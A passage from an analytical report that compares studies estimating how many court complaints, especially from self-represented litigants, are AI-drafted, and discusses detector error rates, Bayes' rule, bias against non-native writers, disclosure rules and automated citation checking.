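| Early 2026 | 36 of 200 | 18.0% | 13.3% to 23.9% |

The study validated its method on 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. Pangram flagged only one, so false positives can't explain the rise to 18%. This is a strong result for such a lenient rule, given that the company warns about false positives in templated writing.

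The validation doesn't show how many AI-assisted complaints Pangram missed. Shah and Levy cite a benchmark on other kinds of writing in which Pangram missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI texts. If those rates held for complaints, the corrected share for early 2026 would be 18% or 19%. If Pangram caught only half of the AI-assisted complaints, the share would be 36%, about the same as Stanford's estimate for Santa Clara. At the 32.4% detection rate that *SnapJudge* reports for mathematical proofs, the share would be 55%. That case is extreme because proofs are unlike complaints and the test used a later version of Pangram, but Shah and Levy's data can't rule it out.

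The sample also overrepresents cases with lawyers. Documents enter the RECAP archive when users of a browser extension open them in the federal system, and those users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and legal researchers. If self-represented litigants use AI more than lawyers do, as the Stanford results suggest, the sample understates AI use in federal complaints as a whole. Shah and Levy therefore recommend treating their figures as a lower bound. The only opposite bias they could think of was that chatbots might encourage self-represented users to upload their complaints to CourtListener or install the extension. They tried several widely used AI tools and couldn't get any of them to do so.

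### Georgetown Law's objections and Stanford's answer

Georgetown Law objects that Shah and Levy relied on a proprietary "black-box algorithm" and cited only one working paper for its accuracy, which had not tested it on legal text. It also raises the concerns mentioned earlier about non-native English speakers and paraphrased AI text, and warns that repeating the method in state courts "would misidentify who is filing and why".

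The objection is right that the benchmark contained no legal text, but the 800 older complaints are legal text and provide a direct measure of false positives. Georgetown's response doesn't mention them. It also describes all 1,600 documents as filings by self-represented litigants, although the sample includes lawyers' complaints, probably in a higher proportion than in the federal courts.

A better objection, related to that second mistake, is that the older complaints came mostly from lawyers, so they provide little evidence about false positives among self-represented people. If 40 of the 800 complaints were from self-represented people, for instance, and Pangram flagged none of them, the true false positive rate for that group could still be as high as about 7%. That rate would not matter much for an estimate of 72%, but it could double an estimate of 7%.

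Georgetown's criticism about missed AI text is valid, and Stanford's calibration goes furthest towards addressing it. PhantomDocket allowed the researchers to measure a detection rate on real court filings. That rate may overstate detection of carefully edited complaints, but it is far better evidence than a benchmark with no legal text.

Calibration doesn't show how the detector works, but it makes that less important, just as a doctor can use a thermometer without understanding it if someone has checked it against known temperatures. The calibration applies only to the version the researchers tested. Pangram Labs released several versions in 2026, so anyone who extends the Stanford series with a newer one will have to calibrate again.

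The calibration prevents bias in the estimate for self-represented litigants only if the researchers compared their new complaints with older ones also filed by self-represented litigants. Such a bias could badly distort the 2024 figure but leave most of the 2026 figure intact, as in the worst case above, where the whole 19% for 2024 was error.

Georgetown's remaining objections concern a different claim, that AI caused the increase in lawsuits. It argues that household debt and weaker federal enforcement could explain why more people sue without a lawyer, and it notes that the upward trend began in 2021, before ChatGPT. These objections are reasonable, and a better-calibrated detector can't resolve them, but they don't explain why complaints have come to resemble AI writing.

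### An index of style in federal complaints

*The New Pro Se* avoids commercial detectors altogether. It covers 12,842 complaints that self-represented plaintiffs filed in federal courts between fiscal years 2018 and 2025, and it scores each one on three features of its wording:

- **Sentence length.** AI text tends to vary less, so a smaller standard deviation counts towards AI.
- **Vocabulary.** The index measures how densely a complaint uses words that are disproportionately common in AI writing.
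- **Lexical diversity.** A window of fixed length, such as 50 words, moves through the text, and the index averages the share of different words in each window. A higher average counts towards AI.

The paper ranks the complaints on each feature and flags those with a combined score above 2.25. That threshold makes sense as a sum of three ranks that each run from 0 to 1, although the paper describes the combined score as an average. Three ranks of 0.75, the point where the top quarter begins, add up to 2.25. A complaint with ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 would score 2.3 and be flagged, while one with ranks of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3 would score 2.2 and not be flagged.

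Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT, so the paper subtracts the share of older complaints above the threshold from the share of newer ones. The difference is 9.8 percentage points for all the complaints, 13.9 for those plaintiffs wrote freely, and 4.3 for those on standard court forms. The paper prints these numbers with a percent sign, but they are not relative increases. If 5% of the freely written complaints had exceeded the threshold before ChatGPT, for example, 18.9% would have exceeded it afterwards.

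A form leaves less room for free prose, and its printed wording dilutes any text a chatbot wrote, so the lower figure for form complaints doesn't necessarily mean that people who use forms avoid chatbots. California's state courts also offer fill-in complaint forms for common disputes, so the share of forms in a sample can affect an estimate there too.

Several checks support the index, some more strongly than others. The quarterly share of flagged complaints rose along with the number of ChatGPT users (rank correlation 0.94). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two series that rise steadily over 11 quarters will correlate strongly. The average changes in style were small. Variation in sentence length fell by 5.8% among freely written complaints, and lexical diversity rose by 1.0%.

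The most persuasive evidence is that the three features increasingly occur together. Before ChatGPT, 2.08% of these complaints ranked in the most AI-like quarter on all three, 1.33 times the share expected by chance if the features were unrelated. Afterwards, the share was 8.31%, or 2.60 times what chance would produce. A general drift in legal style could change each feature separately, but a common source such as a chatbot better explains why they now appear more often in the same documents.

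The result also holds at different thresholds. For freely written complaints, the net increase was 15.4 points at a threshold of 2.00 and 10.3 at 2.50. That range is too wide to give a precise figure, but it is much narrower than the 10% to 98% range that an uncalibrated detector produced in Santa Clara.

The net increase is still closer to a minimum than to an estimate of prevalence, because nobody has tested the index on complaints known to be AI-assisted. For example, the index could miss a chatbot-written complaint with varied sentences.

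Among freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, 79.4% of the flagged ones came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2% of the others, so a few frequent litigants do not account for the whole increase. Flagged complaints also cited more law, with a median of 6.0 references to cases, federal statutes or regulations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. AI-assisted complaints may therefore resemble briefs more closely than older complaints did, which would make PhantomDocket's filings a somewhat better guide to them.

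### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The studies don't support the conclusion that state courts have twice as much AI-assisted text as federal courts, or that filings by self-represented federal plaintiffs have the least of all.

| | Stanford study | Shah and Levy | *The New Pro Se* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | More than a third | 18.0% | 9.8 points (13.9 for freely written complaints) |
| Courts | State courts in two Bay Area counties | Federal courts nationwide | Federal courts nationwide |
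| Filers | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Both, but mostly lawyers | Self-represented plaintiffs only |
| Cases | Civil, without debt collection | Civil, without prisoners' cases | Civil rights and "other statutory" cases |
| Period | 2026 | Early 2026 | Average from ChatGPT's release to fiscal year 2025 |
| What counts | Closer to filings with fake citations than to older filings | Any Pangram probability above zero | A score above 2.25, minus the earlier share |
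| Correction for missed AI text | Yes, using PhantomDocket | No | No |

The mix of filers alone could produce very different totals. Suppose AI use everywhere matched the Santa Clara rates of 72% among self-represented filers and 33% among lawyers. A perfect detector would then find AI use in 34% of complaints in a sample with 3% self-represented complaints, 37% in one with 10%, and 72% in a sample like that of *The New Pro Se*, which contains no lawyers' complaints. Yet *The New Pro Se* reports the lowest figure of the three, so something other than the mix of filers must explain its low figure.

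The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The figure of 9.8 points is an average over almost three years, including 2023, when few litigants had started using chatbots, and it includes nothing from 2026. Pangram flagged 30 of 600 complaints from 2023 to 2025, or 5.0%. Over roughly the same years, the marker index therefore gives the higher figure, which reverses the apparent order of the two federal studies.

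Timing also affects the comparison with the Stanford study. The Pangram sample for 2026 ends by March, while the Stanford researchers published in November. The flagged share rose by 7.5 points between 2025 and early 2026, so it would probably have been above 18% in a federal sample from the autumn.

*The New Pro Se* also reports large differences among the federal circuits, the regions into which the federal courts are grouped. After ChatGPT's release, the index flagged 33.3% of freely written complaints in the Tenth Circuit, which includes Colorado and Utah, but only 14.9% in the Ninth, which includes California. These shares include complaints that would have exceeded the threshold anyway. They don't suggest that the rate is unusually high in the Bay Area's part of the country, but a circuit of nine states is too large to reveal much about two counties.

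The largest difference may be that ScoreMix corrects for AI-assisted text that a detector misses, while the federal studies don't. The 18% is the raw share of complaints flagged, so its closest Stanford counterpart is the uncalibrated range for Santa Clara, which runs from well below 18% to far above it. A direct comparison would require applying Shah and Levy's rule to the Santa Clara complaints and ScoreMix to their 1,600 federal ones. Any gap that remained under the same method could then be attributed to differences between the courts and the people who file in them.

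## Why the estimate cannot prove AI use in a single filing

Calibration corrects the estimated total of AI-drafted complaints, but it can't show whether a particular complaint was flagged by mistake. A missed complaint can offset a false alarm in the total, but the wrongly flagged complaint is still misclassified. *The New Pro Se* therefore says it does not aim to prove AI use in the individual federal complaints it flags, and presents them as complaints in which AI drafting is especially plausible.

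### What a flag is worth

People easily misread a detection rate of 80% as an 80% chance that a flagged complaint is AI-assisted. It is the chance that the detector will flag a complaint if it is AI-assisted. A judge looking at a flagged complaint needs the reverse, which also depends on how common AI-assisted complaints are. Bayes' rule connects the two:

chance that a flagged complaint is AI-assisted = (prevalence × detection rate) / [prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate]

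The probability that a flagged complaint is AI-assisted depends on how common AI use is in the collection it comes from, so the same complaint with the same score could have a different probability in another collection. The invented detector from the earlier examples has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. If 1,000 of 3,000 complaints are AI-assisted, it flags 800 of them and 100 of the other 2,000, so the probability that a flagged complaint is AI-assisted is 800/900, or 89%. If only 100 of 10,000 complaints are AI-assisted, it flags 80 of them and 495 of the other 9,900, and the probability is 80/575, or 14%.

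Every complaint also belongs to several groups with different rates of AI use. Suppose the study is exactly right that 72% of complaints from self-represented litigants in Santa Clara are AI-assisted. A complaint from that group would then be 98% likely to be AI-assisted if the detector flagged it, and 35% likely if it didn't. Most of that probability comes from the group's rate. Even before anyone reads the complaint, 72% exceeds "more likely than not", the usual standard of proof in civil cases, yet it applies equally to the 28% of plaintiffs who wrote theirs without AI.

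A mixture model can also assign each complaint a probability of being AI-assisted. In the earlier example with three score bands and a prevalence of 35%, that probability is 87% for a complaint with a high score, 52% for one with a middle score, and 6% for one with a low score. Across all the complaints, these probabilities average exactly 35%, even though about half of the complaints in the middle band are human-written.

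A second detector may not settle whether a complaint is AI-assisted. If 1% of complaints are AI-assisted and two such detectors make independent errors, the probability that a complaint is AI-assisted is 14% after one flag and 72% after both. The second flag adds almost no evidence if both detectors mistake the same boilerplate for AI text.

### The false positive rate for one writer

These probabilities assume known error rates, but nobody has published them for Pangram or EditLens on PhantomDocket. The next table keeps the detection rate at 80% and varies the false positive rate.

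| False positive rate | Chance that a flag is right if a third of complaints are AI-assisted | Chance that a flag is right if 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 89% |
| 0.7% | 98% | 54% |
| 5% | 89% | 14% |
| 15% | 73% | 5% |

The first two rows are plausible. Shah and Levy's check on older federal complaints is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.7% for Pangram. If Pangram still flags people's own writing that rarely, at least 96% of its flags on their early 2026 complaints are correct. That is good evidence by most standards, though the 0.7% figure comes from a sample of mostly lawyers' complaints.

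The style index in *The New Pro Se* gives weaker evidence about any one document. The share of freely written complaints that look AI-like on all three of the index's features roughly quadrupled after ChatGPT's release. If people writing without AI still produce such complaints at the earlier rate, up to a quarter of those filed after the release could be human-written.

A measured rate is an average over many writers, and the writer of a particular filing may be unusual. Requarth argues in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that Pangram makes inferences and so shares the usual weaknesses of inference. A single article is a much smaller sample than a whole body of text. Other causes can also confound the result, such as when somebody who has read AI-generated text imitates it. A self-represented plaintiff could easily do this by asking a chatbot what a complaint looks like, then writing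 a similar one without its help. Whether that counts as AI assistance is debatable, but no language model wrote or edited the text.

### Who bears the errors

A false alarm only slightly distorts an estimate of prevalence, but when a court or an opponent relies on one, it wrongly implicates someone who did their own writing. Misses benefit people who edit a chatbot's output well, which lawyers are better able to do than most of the public.

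The best-known evidence that detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others is a 2023 Stanford study in the journal *Patterns*. According to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths*, detectors in the study flagged 61% of essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. With that false positive rate and a detection rate of 80%, a flag would raise the probability of AI use from 33% to only 40%. Students have since based claims of national-origin discrimination on the study in cases involving Yale and Palo Alto.

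Those detectors are several generations old, so the 61% is weak evidence about current ones. The small test by Pangram's developers, mentioned earlier, rules out a rate that high for version 3.1. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Pangram 4 or EditLens on non-native writers, let alone on their court filings. Independent tests matter because makers' figures can be badly wrong. According to GradPilot, the US Federal Trade Commission found that Workado's detector, advertised as 98% accurate, scored about 53%, and in August 2025 barred the company from making the 98% claim.

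A low overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a minority of writers. Suppose people wrote 1,000 complaints without AI, 900 by native English speakers and 100 by non-native speakers. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the first group and 10% of the second would produce 9 and 10 false alarms, respectively. The overall false positive rate would be only 1.9%, but non-native speakers, who wrote a tenth of the complaints, would receive more than half of the false accusations.

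This matters particularly for self-represented litigants, who include many non-native speakers. Georgetown Law notes that detectors are also less accurate on documents that mix human and machine writing. A plaintiff who writes an account in Spanish and has a chatbot translate it produces such a document. Flagging it would be correct under the study's definition, but the flag would not mean that a machine had invented the account.

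Self-represented litigants may also find it harder to rebut a flag. A law firm can usually produce earlier drafts, time records and a colleague who saw the work, while a tenant who typed a complaint on a library computer may have only their own word. Because AI use is so common among self-represented litigants, a judge who knows the statistics also has more reason to disbelieve a truthful denial.

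### Pangram in a Texas voter fraud case

Lawyers have started using detector results against each other. *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys* (Koebler, 2026) describes a prosecution for illegal voting in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas. That court requires lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI, and some defence filings stated that the lawyers had prepared portions with an AI tool. The government's lawyers ran several of the filings through Pangram and submitted the results as exhibits. They told the court that the case had "turned into defense by ChatGPT".

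Pangram's results were mixed and did not show that AI had written the filings in full. The government's lawyers argued that most of the text not attributed to AI was quoted from evidence, documents and case law, so "virtually nothing of substance" seemed to come from a human on the defence team. They also cited this as a reason for putting less effort into replying to motions they considered meritless.

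Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026) relays what the defence told 404 Media, which published Koebler's article. Defence lawyer Mario Herrera said that his co-counsel, Nicole Knox, had a medical emergency while they were preparing the case, and that he had to get ready for a federal jury trial in four days. He said that he had reviewed and edited the AI-assisted portions and that the final work was his. He argued that Pangram cannot determine who wrote a document, how they wrote it or whether it states the law correctly, and that the government had not identified any false citations. Knox said that AI "could have never come up with our argument".

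The lawyers had disclosed that they used AI, so the dispute was over how much of the work was AI's. A detector is less help with that question than the government suggested. Even if Pangram labelled every passage correctly, the labels would describe only the wording and couldn't establish who devised the argument. The *IdeaLens* test with human outlines showed that Pangram 4 usually flags text that a model wrote from a person's own plan. A lawyer who worked out every point and had a chatbot write it up would therefore get much the same result as one who asked the chatbot for a motion and filed what it produced.

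The judge, Mark Pittman, agreed with the government about the quality of the filings. He called the arguments superficially persuasive but "fundamentally meritless" and "so clearly generated by artificial intelligence", and noted that the defendant had three experienced lawyers. The passage Koebler quotes does not mention Pangram, and neither article reports a ruling on whether Pangram's results were reliable or admissible. Pittman had no need to make one, because he had a disclosure and his own view of the arguments.

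Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that most of the legal uses he has seen are inside law firms, which check whether junior lawyers and paralegals are drafting with AI. A flag does less harm there, because a supervising lawyer can ask the author and look at the drafts before acting on it.

The closest ruling on detector evidence is *Matter of Newby v. Adelphi University*, in which a New York trial court annulled a misconduct finding against a student in January 2026. The finding had followed a professor's use of an AI detector. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) reports that two other tools had classed the student's work as human-written, and that the judge called the university's decision "without valid basis and devoid of reason". According to *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a guide from the law firm Steptoe, the court objected that the university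 had not considered the student's evidence, which deprived him of a meaningful appeal. The case therefore supports a right to answer a detector's result, but it doesn't establish how much weight that result should carry, and it doesn't bind a California court deciding who drafted a complaint.

### Disclosures and admissions

A filer's own statement is better evidence of AI use than any score, and some courts now require such a statement. An April 2026 order from the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, available from FindLaw, requires a certificate with any filing prepared with the help of AI. The filer must name each tool, explain how they used it, and confirm the accuracy of every part the AI helped prepare. The rule covers self-represented litigants as well as lawyers. If a filing has no certificate, the court assumes the filer did not use AI.

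Such a certificate can show what a detector can't, such as whether the chatbot supplied the law or only corrected the grammar. But it depends on filers knowing the rule and being honest. If a careful lawyer in that court doesn't disclose AI use, that is some evidence that there was none, but it is very little evidence when the filer is a plaintiff who has never heard of the certificate.

Many courts have no rule requiring filers to disclose AI use. Denning reports in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* that North Carolina's Supreme Court has adopted no rule on AI, and that only one of the state's trial court districts has issued an order on it. Where rules exist, people sometimes break them. Spiegel (2026) mentions in *News Roundup* that a court sanctioned an elected district attorney in Wisconsin over an AI-related filing, in a place where local rules required disclosure.

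Admissions of AI use tend to come after somebody has found an error. In a New York case from October 2025, summarised by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the plaintiff pointed out apparently hallucinated citations in a brief. The defendants "vehemently" denied using unvetted AI and claimed that no proof of it existed. Their lawyers then filed another brief with even more hallucinated citations, and eventually admitted that someone had used an AI tool to draft the first one. If the court had relied on the denial, it would have reached the wrong answer. The errors forced the admission, and a detector score probably would not have.

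Explaining an error promptly and fully can help a lawyer. Judge Choe-Groves (2026), sitting in federal court in Delaware, declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed erroneous arguments drafted by generative AI without properly reviewing them. She considered the circumstances he described and his recognition that the matter was serious, but warned that further AI mistakes in the case could lead to sanctions.

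### What a citation check establishes

Looking up a citation and finding no such case proves an error, whether a person or an AI made it, so a court can act on the error without deciding how the brief was drafted. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, describes a case in which the court held a hearing on a brief with fraudulent citations but learned little about their origin. The lawyer presented no evidence on the point and did not call her daughter to testify about the drafting. The lawyer was still responsible for a brief that cited nonexistent cases.

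Inferring AI use from an invented case is usually safe, but not certain. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point to a federal court document from 2009 that discusses a made-up citation, so people did invent citations without language models, though rarely. Their checking system also found several citation errors in briefs filed with state supreme courts before such models existed.

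The opposite inference, that a filing with sound citations is free of AI, is much weaker. Checking citations can't reveal AI use in a complaint that cites no cases, and AI-drafted citations are often real. The Princeton team gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting case citations. About 25% were fake with early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best release of GPT-4o and 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If each citation has an independent 6.57% chance of being fake, a document with ten citations has about a 49% chance of containing at least one fake, and a complaint with two has about a 13% chance. At GPT-4o's best rate, a document with ten citations would contain a fake only 12% of the time.

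Checking every citation by hand is slow, so the team tested whether AI could do it. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, early enough that the originals were unlikely to contain AI text, and inserted errors, ranging from invented cases to misstated holdings, into half of them. They added 300 statements of what a case had decided that language models had written and the team had checked by hand. The full set contained 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty.

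Five models then looked for the errors, both unaided and as agents that could search legal databases and choose what to look up next. The best agent, running GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors, and searching had improved that share by 26.2%. The agent reliably caught invented cases and mismatched names, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers and 83.2% of misstated holdings. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5, and they may well do better.

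False alarms were the agent's larger problem. Its F1 score, which combines missed errors with false alarms, was only 55.0%. With recall of 84.4%, that implies that about 41% of the citations it flagged were faulty, assuming both figures cover the same citations. The proportion would probably be lower in ordinary briefs, where far fewer than a quarter of citations are wrong. Bayes' rule applies to AI-text detectors in the same way, but a person can settle a doubtful citation by reading the court's opinion, and there is usually no equivalent document to check when Pangram flags a complaint.

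That remedy isn't equally available to everyone. GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and some checks failed because the agent could not access page numbers or other legal data. Liu and colleagues note that self-represented litigants generally lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. They call for better public access to case law, which would help these litigants check a chatbot's citations before filing and courts check them afterwards.

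### AI use and the quality of a filing

An accurate citation check also misses much of what makes a filing good or bad. Daniel Ho, the study's co-author, told Focal News that he worries about more than hallucinations, because a model might invent no cases and "still craft a kind of argument that really shouldn't be relied upon". Judge Pittman made this kind of complaint about the Texas filings. Herrera's point that the government had found no false citations doesn't address it, and the Pangram results don't support it, since a detector would score a sound argument and an unsound one alike if the wording were similar.

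In hoping that AI could improve self-represented litigants' complaints, Ho is comparing it with having little access to legal knowledge. A chatbot's draft may be worse than a good lawyer's and still much better than what the plaintiff could have written alone. The share of such complaints that show signs of AI, 72%, doesn't measure whether they state a valid claim more often than those filed in 2022.

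Riana Pfefferkorn suggested to Focal News that future research look at case outcomes. If AI helps people draft documents but not win, she said, they will have to adjust their expectations of it. Researchers could start by comparing how often courts dismiss complaints with high and low detector scores, within the same type of case and among plaintiffs without lawyers. They would not need to know for certain who had used AI, although misclassified complaints would make any difference look smaller than it is. Such comparisons may become more difficult, because the study's authors expect detection to get harder as language models learn to mimic human style.
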